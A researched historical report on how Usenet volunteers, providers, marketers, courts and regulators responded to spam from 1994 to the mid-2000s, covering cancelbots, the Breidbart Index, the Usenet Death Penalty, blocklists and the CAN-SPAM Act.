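The most careful defence came from Robinson, who had circulated the report about Thomas and had no stake in the firm. He argued on com-priv that sending a message broke no law and that people often posted off topic by mistake. He added that the text was not a plain advertisement and that readers of an immigration list would have accepted it. Even if it had broken the National Science Foundation's acceptable use policy, he said, a government rule about the content of messages might be unconstitutional. Hall (1994), in *Advertisements and lawsuits*,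 quotes his conclusion that the provider had cut off a customer "merely on the basis of complaints" about a lawful message.

Herbert answered that the lawyers had posted some 5,000 separate messages, had almost certainly breached the provider's standard agreement and had done the same thing before. These facts made it hard to call the posts a mistake. Godwin, a free-speech lawyer, said he would have been "in the front lines" defending Siegel if she had posted even a clearly offensive message to one newsgroup, or cross-posted it to a reasonable number. He objected to separate posting on such a scale because one user could use it to make a shared forum useless to everyone else.

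Campbell added that television advertisers pay for their airtime, whereas Canter and Siegel paid $30 a month and left sites and readers around the world to pay for the rest. Campbell compared the posts to unsolicited fax advertising, which many places had banned because the recipient paid for the paper and ink.

The argument about cost is stronger. Robinson was probably right that the posts were legal, but a right to speak does not oblige other people to store and deliver thousands of copies. The US constitution protects speech from the government, and Internet Direct and Netcom were private companies. His constitutional point applied better to the National Science Foundation's policy, which was a government rule. Critics also weakened their case by objecting to advertising itself. Mossberg cited the foundation's policy against Canter, and Internet Direct's contract restricted all advertising,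 although the company said afterwards that it opposed only spam.

### What did the lawyers earn?

Canter paid nothing beyond his $30 monthly fee to send the April posts, according to the New York Times. By July he and Siegel were claiming $100,000 in new business, and in an interview that December they also claimed 1,000 new clients.

The two figures are consistent, since 1,000 individual clients at $95 each would have paid $95,000, and some couples at $145 would bring the total to $100,000. But the lawyers may have worked out one figure from the other. Neither Time nor Campbell reported seeing any financial accounts, and Campbell found nobody who took the claim seriously. The $100,000 was also income, not profit, since the firm still had to prepare the applications. The lawyers had a reason to exaggerate, because they were selling a book and a service based on the same method.

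Some evidence suggests that they got a good response. Within a week, Canter told the Times he was pleased with it. Cybersell did not exist yet, although he was already planning a book. In 2002, long after he had stopped practising law, he still called the posts a very effective way to advertise, according to Techdirt's *Talking With The Inventor Of Spam*. A profit is plausible because the posts cost so little, but the only evidence for its size is the couple's own claim.

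### The disbarment

Canter and Siegel had been in trouble with regulators long before they used Usenet. In 1987 the Florida Supreme Court suspended both from practice for 90 days for a scheme to misrepresent facts, according to Campbell. The next year Canter resigned permanently from the Florida bar rather than fight new charges that included neglect, perjury and misuse of clients' money. Siegel told the New York Times that those charges were unfounded.

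The day after the April posts, Mossberg suggested that state bars would be interested in them. By August 1994 Tennessee, where Canter still held a licence, was investigating the couple, and the state's Supreme Court disbarred him on 5 June 1997. The notice from the court's Board of Professional Responsibility (1997) lists several grounds, although later accounts often attribute the disbarment to the advertisement. The first ground was that he had placed an unsolicited advertisement on more than 5,000 newsgroups and 10,000 email lists, in breach of the rules on lawyers' advertising and of recipients' privacy. He had also neglected clients, charged one an improper fee and misappropriated $350 that he held for another. He had kept money withheld from an employee's pay and written the employee paycheques that his account could not cover. He also received a concurrent one-year suspension, and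 the notice does not state which conduct led to which penalty, so it is unclear whether he would have been disbarred for the advertisement alone.

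## Which sanctions did Usenet volunteers use, and how well did they work?

Usenet volunteers relied mainly on three sanctions. They deleted mass postings with cancel messages, published signed lists of junk posts that readers and sites could choose to hide, and threatened providers that tolerated spammers with the Usenet Death Penalty, the deletion of every post from that provider. The threat against providers worked best. Several large companies changed their practices within days because they had paying customers who would complain. Cancel messages removed a great deal of spam, but spammers kept posting, and by April 1998 the volunteers were frustrated enough to go on strike.

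### How cancel messages worked

The program that deleted Canter and Siegel's posts in June 1994 was an early cancelbot, meaning a program that looks for posts matching a pattern and sends a cancel message for each one. Skirvin (1999), in *Cancel Messages*, a guide for Usenet users, describes how such cancels worked:

1. The operator's software scans newsgroups for repeated text, and the operator confirms that there are enough copies to count as spam.
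2. For each copy, the cancelbot sends out a new post, whose header contains the words "Control: cancel" and the copy's unique identifier.
3. The cancel passes from server to server like any other post.
4. Each server that accepts cancels deletes the copy with that identifier.

Servers were supposed to ignore a cancel unless it appeared to come from the author of the original post. Cancelbots got round this by copying the author's name into the header (Southwick, 1996, *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ*). A volunteer's cancel was therefore technically a forgery, and volunteers adopted conventions that let others tell their cancels from a vandal's.

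Each canceller gave an email address for complaints and was expected to read them. The cancel's identifier was the original post's identifier with "cancel." in front, so if two volunteers cancelled the same post, servers discarded the second cancel as a duplicate. Cancellers also added an imaginary site called "cyberspam" to each cancel's list of the servers it had passed through. Servers do not offer a message to a site already on this list, so administrators who did not want spam cancels could register "cyberspam" as another name for their own site and would never receive them.

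Skirvin reproduces a cancel sent on 8 June 1997 by Chris Lewis, a Canadian computer specialist and the most prominent of the volunteers. It deleted an advertisement about selling photographs from alt.recovery.aa, a group for recovering alcoholics. The cancel recorded 503 posts of the same kind from the same user that day and listed the provider's addresses for complaints. Lewis had started almost by accident in December 1994, when someone attacked the hackers' newsgroup alt.2600 by cancelling every message in it and flooding it with thousands of others. He did much of the cleaning up and found that he had built a working cancelbot.

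Mistakes could do a lot of damage. Richard Depew, one of the first people to use cancelbots widely, made a spelling error that flooded an administrators' newsgroup for several hours. Another operator's misconfigured program cancelled everything that came from Netcom. The volunteers therefore did not share their programs with beginners, and Skirvin compared sharing them to "handing out loaded guns with no safeties". The work was unpaid, and he warned anyone thinking of running a cancelbot to expect floods of hostile mail and attempted break-ins, to get an unlisted phone number and to have a good lawyer.

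### Counting copies

The volunteers needed a rule for what to delete, and they chose one based only on the number of copies. Seth Breidbart invented the measure they used. The Breidbart Index is the sum, over all copies of a message, of the square root of the number of newsgroups in which each copy appeared:

BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of separate copies, and n₁ is the number of groups named on the first copy, n₂ on the second, and so on. Skirvin and Lewis (1998), in *Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines*, set the limit at 20 over any 45-day period. The table applies the formula to several ways of posting the same message.

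| What the person posts | Calculation | Index | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, cross-posted to 9 groups | √9 | 3 | No |
| 4 copies, each cross-posted to 9 groups | 4 × √9 | 12 | No |
| 9 copies, each cross-posted to 4 groups | 9 × √4 | 18 | No |
| 20 copies, each to 1 group | 20 × √1 | 20 | Yes |
| 5,000 copies, each to 1 group | 5,000 × √1 | 5,000 | Yes |

The second and third rows both cover 36 groups, but the third has a higher index because it uses more copies. The index uses the square root because cross-posting burdens servers much less than posting separate copies. A single cross-posted copy could never break the rule, because it would have to list 400 groups, which Usenet software did not allow. The last row is roughly what Canter and Siegel did in April 1994, and its index is 250 times the limit.

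The limit changed over time. Paul Vixie, a network engineer, sent a mailing list the rules as they stood in October 1995. Volunteers had just lowered the limit from 25 separate copies to 20, and they applied the index only to people who posted at least five copies. Rahul Dhesi, an early supporter of cancelbots, wanted to delete anything posted more than five times in ten days. Cancelmoose, an anonymous volunteer, began cancelling spam in 1994 and won wide trust by announcing each deletion. Cancelmoose refused to name a number, expecting people to post one copy fewer than any limit the volunteers set.

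Skirvin and Lewis calculated that a careful advertiser could still reach about 125 groups without passing the limit. They described an experimental index that averaged the existing index with the number of groups, which would have cut the maximum to 35 groups. Volunteers did not adopt it as a general rule, though the Dutch newsgroups used a variant.

### Why volunteers ignored content

The rule applied equally to advertisements, prayers and political appeals. In 1995 Lewis cancelled mass posts by Austin Bastable, a Canadian with multiple sclerosis who was campaigning for the right to assisted death. Lewis said he sympathised with Bastable's position but that "spam is spam".

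Skirvin gives several reasons for this restriction. The best guess at the time was that cancelling messages based on their number was legal in the United States and cancelling them based on their content was not, although no court had ruled on either. Volunteers also feared that deleting messages for what they said would lead to general censorship. Skirvin compares cancelling by number to stopping someone from shouting through a megaphone at night, which does not censor the words. The volunteers also depended on other administrators' consent. A canceller whose purpose people rejected would receive many complaints and probably lose their account.

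Some evidence supported the last point. Soon after Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law against indecent material online, a Netcom user began cancelling everything in the sex newsgroups as "indecent filth". Netcom closed the account within hours. Somebody also cancelled posts that quoted the Church of Scientology's secret scriptures, and Skirvin says the evidence pointed to the church. People tracked down several of the accounts responsible, and the cancellations made the newsgroup about Scientology far more popular.

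The volunteers could not entirely avoid judging content, because someone had to decide whether two posts were copies of the same message. Skirvin and Lewis counted posts as identical if they were "advertising the same service", even if the wording differed. Volunteers also had a rule about one particular text, the chain letter "Make Money Fast", and deleted every copy on sight, on the theory that it had passed the limit years before. Still, anyone could check a count, and it was much harder to dispute that a post was the 500th copy than to dispute that it was offensive. In a straw poll in administrators' newsgroups in December 1994, as many as 90% of those who answered approved of cancelling mass posts even when the author had adapted each copy to its newsgroup. Readers of these groups cared about spam more than most users did, so the poll measures support among administrators and activists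 rather than on Usenet as a whole.

### Forged cancels

The lack of security that let volunteers delete spam also allowed anyone to delete any message. In September 1996 unknown attackers sent tens of thousands of cancels. They used invented site names in the style of "cyberspam", such as "geekcancel" for the computing groups and an antisemitic slur for a group about Israel. The attack stopped after a few days, and Lewis reposted more than 25,000 messages, virtually all of those deleted.

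Later an anonymous programmer called HipCrime published NewsAgent, a program that let anyone cancel posts in bulk. HipCrime's stated argument was that if one person may cancel posts, everyone may, but HipCrime used the program against moderated groups, administrators' groups and anything else HipCrime disliked. Administrators soon learned to filter out its cancels, but later versions destroyed posts in other ways. Volunteers also ran Dave the Resurrector, a program that automatically reposted cancelled messages in the groups about network abuse. Most attackers sent their cancels through servers that let the public post without an account, so administrators began closing those servers.

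Some sites avoided the problem by refusing all cancels. By 1999 these sites included America Online (AOL), one of the largest consumer services, and Dejanews, the main search engine for Usenet. A post that volunteers had cancelled almost everywhere else could therefore still reach AOL's subscribers.

Cancelmoose's answer was NoCeM (pronounced "No See 'Em"), a system in which a volunteer publishes a list of junk posts and signs it with PGP, an encryption program whose signatures are very hard to forge. The list has no effect unless a reader or site administrator decides to trust the signer. The reader's software can then hide the posts, or the administrator can delete them from the site. With NoCeM, volunteers no longer had to forge messages or delete other people's posts without their permission, but people had to install it. In early 1996 only Unix users had a newsreader that supported it,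 and in 1999 Skirvin still described support as growing slowly. Cancels, by contrast, took effect on any server whose administrator had not turned them off.

### The Usenet Death Penalty

Cancels and NoCeM dealt with posts after a spammer had sent them. To stop spam earlier, volunteers put pressure on the spammer's provider. The first software for cutting off a whole site dates from 1990, when Karl Kleinpaste wrote a 28-line program, and Eliot Lear later coined the name "Usenet Death Penalty". There were three forms:

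- In a passive penalty, administrators set their own servers to refuse all posts from the provider.
- In an active penalty, volunteers cancelled all posts from the provider wherever they had spread.
- A partial penalty applied only to certain newsgroups.

The active form was more controversial because volunteers carried it out on other people's servers. Skirvin says they reserved it for providers that had allowed abuse for weeks. Volunteers first sent warnings and then debated in public whether to act. If they reached a consensus to act, the provider had a week to fix the problem.

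Skirvin judged the penalty "more politically than technically effective". It could not silence a provider completely while AOL and others ignored cancels, but the threat alone made most providers act. Dennis McClain-Furmansky, a spokesman for the volunteers, said in CNN's *Spamming leads to UUNET 'death penalty'* (1997), a Reuters report, that the purpose was to "mobilize the user base" so that customers would demand better service from the company they paid.

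Volunteers had used this sanction on large companies before the best-known case. In October 1996, Alan Brown wrote to a mailing list from New Zealand that they had used it several times against big sites, most recently Prodigy, a consumer online service. In his experience it was "extremely" effective and seldom lasted more than 24 hours.

### UUNET, August 1997

The best-documented case involved UUNET, which by 1997 called itself the largest provider in the world. Volunteers complained that it did little or nothing about spam from its dial-up customers. Brian Moore, a British administrator, had cancelled hundreds of pornographic advertisements in a newsgroup for survivors of sexual abuse. He told Reuters that he had sent UUNET about 50 complaints in a week and received only form letters.

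The volunteers demanded that UUNET control these customers, and at 5 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 1 August they began cancelling everything posted from its dial-up lines. One administrator said his server handled a million messages that day for the first time, of which about 40% were spam, 40% were cancels and 20% were legitimate posts. McClain-Furmansky estimated that about half of all spam cancels were for posts from UUNET's dial-up lines. If each cancel matched one post, those lines produced about as many messages on that server as all legitimate users combined. This is a rough estimate based on figures from two interested parties, but it explains why volunteers singled out UUNET.

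On 5 August UUNET (1997) issued a press release that denied any neglect. It said that more than 99% of its spam investigations involved customers of companies that resold its connections. It attributed the penalty to a misunderstanding, said it believed the volunteers' actions were illegal and promised to refer the matter to the police. It also announced that it would introduce technology to trace the source of spam, stop relaying email for outsiders and block newsgroup posts from anyone whose identity it could not verify. The last measure meant that UUNET's own single-user dial-up customers could not post through its news servers until it had a way to verify them.

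The release also listed a complaints mailbox among UUNET's existing safeguards. Two days later, a subscriber to a network operators' mailing list wrote that the mailbox had only ever sent automatic replies and had stopped working around the time the penalty began.

The volunteers lifted the penalty at 5 p.m. Eastern time on 6 August, after just under five days, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam. According to *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), a news report of the same day, McClain-Furmansky also credited restraint by UUNET's users, more filtering at other sites and spammers' moves to other providers. He thought the penalty had "probably instigated" UUNET's new policy. The company would not say whether it had, and its executives said they had already been planning to act. The timing supports McClain-Furmansky's view, since UUNET tightened its rules four days after the penalty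 began. The volunteers gave no figures for the decrease, and some of the spam may only have moved elsewhere.

When the volunteers announced on Usenet that the penalty was over, someone, apparently an opponent of the penalty, cancelled the announcement.

### CompuServe, Netcom and Excite@Home

Later cases were shorter. On 18 November 1997 volunteers began an active penalty against CompuServe, another large online service, over spam from its network. They lifted it the next day, after the company introduced anti-spam measures and a new acceptable use policy. We can't infer from this quick settlement how much spam its customers sent afterwards.

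Volunteers threatened to cancel all posts by customers of Netcom, which had closed Canter's account in 1994, from 23 February 1998. Netcom acted to reduce the number of marketing messages, and the volunteers withdrew the threat before carrying it out. Gene Shimshock, Netcom's vice president for marketing, said the company "treated this threat very seriously" because many of its 500,000 customers used Usenet (*Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam*, Internet News, 1998). Again, nobody published a count of spam before and after.

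The case of Excite@Home, which sold internet access over cable television lines, gives a rough measure of how well the sanctions worked. Spammers were finding misconfigured proxies on its customers' home computers. A proxy passes on traffic for other machines, so a stranger who used one could post as if from the customer's address. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (2000) reported that the volunteers' organiser, David Ritz of Milwaukee, accused the company of refusing to deal with the problem or even discuss it. In their notice, as a reader quoted it on the technology site Slashdot (2000), the volunteers promised "a full active Usenet Death Penalty" at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 18 January 2000. By then the notice had been public for at least six days.

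The threat mobilised some customers. Scott Greczkowski, who ran a group of 250 @Home users in Connecticut, told members to support the penalty even though they would lose service, and to demand refunds if it took effect. Excite@Home began scanning its customers' computers for open proxies, and the volunteers called off the penalty before the deadline. They warned that they would impose it without further notice if the abuse returned within a month. The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000) reported early estimates that the company's spam had fallen to a tenth of its level a week earlier. This drop is the best evidence that a threat reduced spam, though the estimates cover only a few days and the volunteers had an interest in declaring success.

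The tool also worked abroad and against other kinds of abuse. In December 1999 volunteers imposed a penalty on VSNL and SILNET, the two largest providers in India, because a user there was sending forged cancels. The volunteers lifted the penalty after the companies blocked the user's route to their news servers. In 2002 they lifted another, against the British broadband service Blueyonder, after a review of its abuse procedures. Ritz said the purpose was "to seek remedy" and not to punish (The Register, 2002).

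Most of these cases ended well, but newspapers had less reason to report penalties that dragged on. At least one did drag on, when a provider called ACSI spent about a month under a death penalty in the late 1990s. According to a newsgroup moderator who was fed up with its customers, ACSI had published a policy and set up a program to answer complaints, but also appeared to be signing up new email spammers. A provider that earned money from spammers had less to fear from angry Usenet readers than one that served half a million households.

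### Was it vigilante censorship?

Critics called the volunteers vigilantes. Dave Hayes, who spoke for a group called the Freedom Knights, told Reuters that the penalty against UUNET was "by far the worst censorship action the Net has seen". He defended unsolicited advertising as free speech, and his own site ignored cancels and refused to pass them on. UUNET considered the penalty illegal, but a company official was vague when a reporter asked which laws the volunteers had broken.

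The volunteers' main reply was that nobody had to obey them. Each site's owner decided which messages to accept, and an administrator who disliked spam cancels could avoid them by registering the "cyberspam" name. Skirvin wrote that the rules came from "your administrators and those that they choose to listen to". Southwick's guide was less diplomatic and jokingly gave the reasons for cancelling spam as "We hate it", "It feels good" and "We can".

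The reply is a strong answer to the charge of censorship by force, especially for passive penalties. A passive penalty is only a decision by some people not to carry others' messages, the same right Netcom had claimed when it turned Canter away. The reply is weaker for active cancels, because administrators received them by default and had to opt out, and ordinary readers had no say unless their administrator asked them. People quarrelled over consent in July 1998, when the founders of free.*, a new family of newsgroups, declared that no cancels would apply there. Some cancellers were outraged at being given orders without discussion. Others asked how cancellers who ignored a group's wishes were any better than the vandals.

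The death penalty also abandoned the principle of counting copies, because volunteers deleted every post from the provider, including those of customers who had posted once to a suitable group. Ritz conceded that Rogers and Shaw, two Canadian companies that sold @Home's service, generally responded well to complaints but would suffer with the rest. The volunteers were using innocent customers to pressure the provider. That may have been the only thing that worked, but the comparison with a megaphone does not justify it.

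No one supervised the volunteers either. David Stodolsky set up a mailing list, Judges-L, to take charge of cancels, but it dissolved after a short, angry argument because few people wanted such an authority. By 1999 a program called Cosmo Roadkill was sending more cancels than anyone else's, and its anonymous operator never answered complaints. Skirvin could report only that "at least people are outraged". Vixie saw the danger of giving this power to someone like himself. In 1995 he wrote that, if he could, he would cancel every post from customers of a provider with a bad record until the provider behaved responsibly, and he suggested that readers should be glad he wasn't in charge.

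### The strike of April 1998

By early 1998 Lewis thought the cancellers were making the problem easier to ignore. He complained that too many providers were slow to police their own customers, and that providers were turning off cancels on their own servers while still relying on volunteers to remove spam before it arrived. He and about 40 other volunteers announced that they would stop cancelling spam indefinitely from 3 April. He described the previous years as trench warfare, "moving the line back and forth a few yards", according to Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*.

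Lewis estimated that spam and the cancels sent against it made up 80% of Usenet traffic, the same share the administrator had reported during the UUNET case. The strikers expected servers without filters to slow down and perhaps crash, forcing their owners to install NoCeM or other tools.

Some servers did crash, mostly those of small providers that had no filters, but Usenet as a whole kept working, partly because the strike was incomplete. The operator of the program Cosmo Roadkill did not join, and Skirvin later credited that program with cancelling most of Usenet's spam by itself. If that was already true in April 1998, the strikers had withdrawn only a minority of the cancels. Many larger sites also had their own filters. The strike left more spam on servers' disks, but it also removed some of their load, because each cancel was itself a message that servers had to receive and store.

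Lewis ended the strike after two weeks. He said it had made people more aware of spam and had pushed smaller providers and administrators into installing filters. Some alt newsgroups may not have survived. The strike failed to prove that Usenet would collapse without volunteers, and it suggests that by then sites could do much of the volunteers' work themselves.

### Usenet II

In 1998 other administrators opened Usenet II, an attempt to start again with rules built in. Its supporters included respected figures such as Russ Allbery, who ran Stanford University's news servers. A steering committee appointed "czars" to oversee groups on particular subjects, and only sites that kept the rules, called "sound" sites, could exchange news with one another.

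Usenet II had strict rules. Every post needed a valid email address, and no message could start a discussion in more than three groups. A person could post the same message up to three times but could not repeat it every day or week. Usenet II's software cancelled anything cross-posted to the ordinary Usenet. More importantly, a site had to meet Usenet II's conditions before it could join, whereas any site with one willing neighbour could send posts to the whole of the old Usenet, and volunteers then had to clean up after it.

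It never replaced the original, and its website went offline in 2010 or 2011. The usual explanation, which is poorly documented, is that its organisers lost their reason to continue as filters on the old Usenet improved and spammers moved to email. Lewis, who was filtering mail for a company with more than 45,000 employees, described much the same change in 2002, saying that the spammers had failed on Usenet but those who used email were still in business.

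## What worked against email spam when voluntary restraint did not?

The measures that worked best against email spam did not need the sender's cooperation. Mail servers that refused connections from known spam sources kept most of it out of inboxes, and pressure from card networks on a few banks badly hurt the sellers who paid for it. Promises by bulk mailers, and a US law that depended largely on senders obeying it, changed how reputable companies behaved but had little visible effect on anyone else.

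Usenet volunteers could delete a public post from thousands of servers, but no outsider could cancel an email, which went straight to a private mailbox. Either the receiving company had to refuse the email or somebody had to stop the sender.

### The bulk mailers' own council

By 1997 the best-known sender of spam was Cyber Promotions, whose president, Sanford Wallace, called himself the "Spam King". According to Arthur's newspaper article *Internet* (1997), the company sent up to 20 million emails a day. It connected to the internet through AGIS, a Michigan company that ran a national backbone and sold capacity to smaller providers. According to Internet News' *AGIS Backbone Buckles*, AGIS's president, Phillip Lawlor, believed that providers were not responsible for the content of the mail they carried.

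That spring AGIS and its bulk-mail customers founded the Internet E-Mail Marketing Council (IEMMC). AGIS (1997) explained the reasoning in a press release. If it disconnected the bulk mailers, they would "continue to abuse the Internet from somewhere else", so it preferred to have them police one another. The release lists five members: Cyber Promotions, Cybertize E-mail, Integrated Media Promotions, ISG and Quantum Communications. They planned to:

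- keep a "global remove list", where anyone could register an address to stop members' mail
- identify the sender accurately in every message
- use other companies' mail servers only with permission
- refrain from electronic retaliation against critics

The council also announced its first punishment. On 16 May it caught someone sending bulk mail through UUNET's servers without permission, and Quantum closed that person's account.

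AGIS said that council members had suspended bulk mail through its network on 25 May and would not resume until the council had a working filter and acceptable use policies. Network operators noticed little change. Gary Miller wrote that a sender he identified with Cyber Promotions had sent more than 10,000 messages through one of his servers that weekend. Becker (1997), in *AGIS, IEMMC Halt Bulk E-Mail*, asked whether the mail had come through AGIS, since members had promised only to stop using that network. John Levine replied that his logs showed plenty of spam coming directly from AGIS customers, and that Cyber Promotions was also reaching him through another provider.

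Tests of the remove list gave contradictory results. Jon Lewis created an email account solely for the test and added it to the list on 18 June. By October it had received no spam. Mansfield (1997), in *Web Biz Universal Remove List Update*, did the same and got "the exact opposite result". Falk (1997) wrote in the same discussion that a friend had found a copy of the list on a spammer's website, although he remembered AGIS saying that the council would use it as a filter and not hand it to members. A leaked opt-out list can be worse than none because it gives other spammers working addresses.

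The council's most useful measure seems to have been a label. Members' messages carried a line in the header (the technical part of an email that most readers never see) marking them as advertisements, and administrators could set their servers to discard them. When the council collapsed, John Tamplin (1997), who worked for a provider in Alabama, was sorry to lose the label, and another operator wrote that it had "made spam almost not a nuisance". People also did not have to trust the mailers with their addresses, as they did with the remove list.

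Meanwhile, pressure on AGIS had grown. In June, a subscriber to a network operators' mailing list counted more than ten mid-sized providers that had announced they were leaving, out of about 175 companies that resold AGIS's service. Attackers also flooded its network. CNN (1997) quoted a complaint that both sides had used "unethical and illegal practices" to bring down each other's systems. On 16 September, after a flood had shut down three of its switching stations, AGIS cut off Cyber Promotions without notice, and the council collapsed within a week.

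Cyber Promotions sued, and on 30 September a federal judge, Anita Brody, ordered AGIS to reconnect it until 16 October or until it found another provider. In March AGIS had signed a contract that acknowledged the company's business and promised 30 days' notice, because both sides expected pressure to disconnect it. *Historical AGIS/Cyberpromo Article* (Brennan, 1997) reports that Brody admitted to a "strong personal distaste" for the business but held that an unpopular company could still have its contracts enforced. AGIS's case was also weaker because it still served other bulk mailers and attackers were still flooding it. Lawlor told Brennan that he regretted taking the mailers on and said, "I would like some law I can enforce."

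### The advertising industry's opt-out list

The Direct Marketing Association (DMA), the largest trade association for direct marketers in the United States, was considering an opt-out service before the council existed. It asked whether such a service was feasible in its *Direct Marketing Association E-Mail Preference Service Request for Information* (1996), and the service opened in January 2000. Consumers registered for free and had to renew every year. Marketers sent in their mailing lists, and the DMA removed the registered addresses and returned the rest. Members had to take part, and other companies could do so for $100 a year, according to The Register's *Work hard for your spam bust* (2000).

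This was safer than the council's list, because a marketer could learn only about addresses it already had. But it missed the senders of the most objectionable spam, who The Register noted were pornographers, lottery swindlers and others outside the association. ClickZ's *Who's Suppressing Whom?*, a marketer's column, argued that most spammers worked from abroad with addresses they had collected or guessed, so no list would deter them. The writer had also worried that the service endorsed unsolicited mail by letting people opt out of it. ClickZ noted that the DMA's later rules on honest subject lines and opt-outs also applied only to its members.

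The association also refused to let internet providers take part in the service, which disappointed an anti-spam group that had been negotiating with the DMA, as Chief Marketer's *DMA Denies Internet Service Providers Access to E-MPS* reported. DMA's *The Email Preference Service*, a help page for consumers, warned that "unscrupulous companies" gave the DMA's website as their unsubscribe address without ever checking their lists against the service. Consumers had to register and renew, while the companies that sent most of the spam could ignore the service without penalty.

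According to Internet News' *DMA's e-Mail Guidelines*, the DMA once came close to supporting opt-in, under which companies would email only people who had asked. It backed off because unsolicited email seemed too similar to the postal advertising its members had always sent.

### Blocklists

Paul Vixie, the engineer who had wanted to cancel every Usenet post from badly run providers, helped build something similar for email. He and Dave Rand founded the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), which from 1997 published the Realtime Blackhole List. It was a blocklist, meaning a shared list of network addresses whose mail the list's users refuse. In its first form, subscribing networks dropped all traffic from listed addresses, but a later version let an ordinary mail server check each sender:

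1. A computer with the address 192.0.2.99 connects and offers a message.
2. The server reverses the four numbers and adds the blocklist's name, which gives a lookup name beginning 99.2.0.192.
3. It looks this name up in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory for turning names into addresses.
4. If the sender is on the list, the directory returns a reserved code such as 127.0.0.2, and the server refuses the message. If there is no entry, the server goes on to accept or filter it.

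A mail server checks a blocklist before receiving a message, so the check uses almost no resources. Like the signed lists on Usenet, a blocklist affects only the sites that choose to use it.

The best early figures come from *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. FTC staff interviewed 98 people and required nine large email providers to hand over data. Some providers said they refused more than 80% of incoming email at the moment of connection, because the source was clearly sending spam, and then filtered the rest. The 80% figure includes blocking based on providers' own records as well as on shared lists. The providers paid for the equipment, and many created junk-mail folders so that customers could recover legitimate messages caught by the filters.

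Spammers responded by hiding behind other people's addresses. According to *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of the spam business by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, blocklists and the closing of badly secured servers pushed senders towards botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by criminals. By 2004, according to estimates the FTC collected, 60% to 80% of spam came from such machines. Many providers then stopped home computers from sending mail directly to other companies' servers and capped how much each customer could send. One provider told the FTC that these measures nearly eliminated spam sent through infected machines on its network. But there were thousands of providers, and spammers could move to those that had not taken these steps.

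Blocklists also block innocent senders, because a listed server may carry mail for many other customers. Marketers may also disagree with a list's definition of permission. Internet News' *MAPS again at odds with e mail firms* reports that the owner of Exactis, an email marketing company, won a temporary restraining order against MAPS in November 2000. MAPS still went on to create another list, of companies that mailed people without first confirming their consent, a practice many marketers considered legitimate.

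Blocklist operators also quarrelled with one another and faced lawsuits. ORBS, a list based in New Zealand, tested mail servers for vulnerabilities without permission. MAPS considered the tests abusive and listed ORBS's own servers in August 1999. ORBS closed in 2001 after being sued. A US court later ordered Spamhaus, a blocklist based in Britain, to pay a listed marketer $11.7 million after Spamhaus declined to defend the case. By 2011, appeals had cut the sum to $3.

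### Suing for trespass

Some providers went to court themselves. CompuServe, the online service that Usenet volunteers penalised that November, had told Cyber Promotions to stop mailing its subscribers and had tried to block the mail. Cyber Promotions evaded the blocks and sent more. The US had no law on email spam yet, so CompuServe relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone else's movable property. Spam Resource's *Blast from the Past* compares this to meddling with a person's horse or wagon.

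On 3 February 1997 a federal court in Ohio granted CompuServe a preliminary injunction against a sender of spam. The judge reasoned that CompuServe could refuse mail from a sender it had told to stop, even though it was connected to the internet. The spam had also harmed CompuServe by using up disk space and processing power and driving subscribers away. Free speech was no defence, because CompuServe was a private company. Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VIII* reprints the decision.

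Other providers won similar orders. *EarthLink eats spammers for lunch* (Benn, 1997) reported that in May 1997 a Los Angeles judge barred Cyber Promotions from mailing EarthLink's customers or falsely using EarthLink's name in its messages. Cyber Promotions agreed to a $2 million judgment the next March. *EarthLink Wins $2 Million Judgment Against Cyber Promotions* (Internet News, 1998) noted that the company's website no longer seemed to work, but that the reporter was still getting spam.

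Property law let CompuServe refuse Cyber Promotions' mail because CompuServe had never agreed to accept it. In the same year, contract law required AGIS to carry the company's mail because AGIS had agreed to do so.

The suits were slow and expensive, and each one protected one company from one sender it could identify. In 2003 California's highest court narrowed the rule by requiring proof that the messages had damaged or disrupted the computers. Losing did not stop Wallace either. In 2008 a federal court ordered him and Walt Rines, the former president of the bulk mailers' council, to pay about $230 million for sending junk messages to users of the social network MySpace.

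### The CAN-SPAM Act

Lawlor had wanted a federal law, and the CAN-SPAM Act took effect on 1 January 2004. It allowed unsolicited advertising by email but required senders to identify themselves accurately, avoid misleading subject lines, give a postal address and stop mailing people within ten business days of their opting out. The Act also overrode most state rules on commercial email. Twenty states had required a label in the subject line, usually "ADV", on at least some messages.

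Whether the Act worked depends on whose mail the researchers looked at.

| Researchers | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FTC staff, 2005 | 100 leading online retailers | All offered an opt-out, and 89% honoured it |
| MX Logic, a filtering company, 2004 | 10,000 spam messages a week | About 3% complied over the year |
| Grimes, 2004 and 2006 | 1,133 and then 801 unsolicited advertisements | 14.3% and then 5.7% met three basic requirements |
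| Kigerl, 2009 | 2,071,965 spam emails from 1998 to 2008 | No observable effect on the amount of spam |

The MX Logic figures come from Small Business Computing's *CAN-SPAM Taking Effect?*, which also reported that monthly compliance rose from 0.54% in July to 7% in December. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, used the most demanding method, grouping the messages by month and testing whether the trend changed when the Act began. Compliance did not change for two of the three requirements he tested, and it fell for the third. The share of spam from American addresses did not fall, so he found no sign that the Act had driven senders abroad.

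His messages came from bait addresses set up to attract spam, so they over-represent the worst senders, just as the FTC's list of top retailers over-represents the best. Lydia Parnes of the FTC overlooked this difference when she announced the agency's findings. Chief Marketer reported that she contrasted the 89% with an earlier finding that 66% of opt-out links in commercial email did not work. The earlier figure covered commercial email in general, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of companies.

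Evidence on total volume also conflicted. In 2004 Senator John McCain told a U.S. Senate hearing that spam had risen from 45% of email to between 64% and 83% in a year. By late 2005 the FTC was reporting a decline, citing MX Logic's measurement of 67% for the first eight months of the year and America Online's announcement that its members had received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. Better filters can explain America Online's figure even if senders changed nothing.

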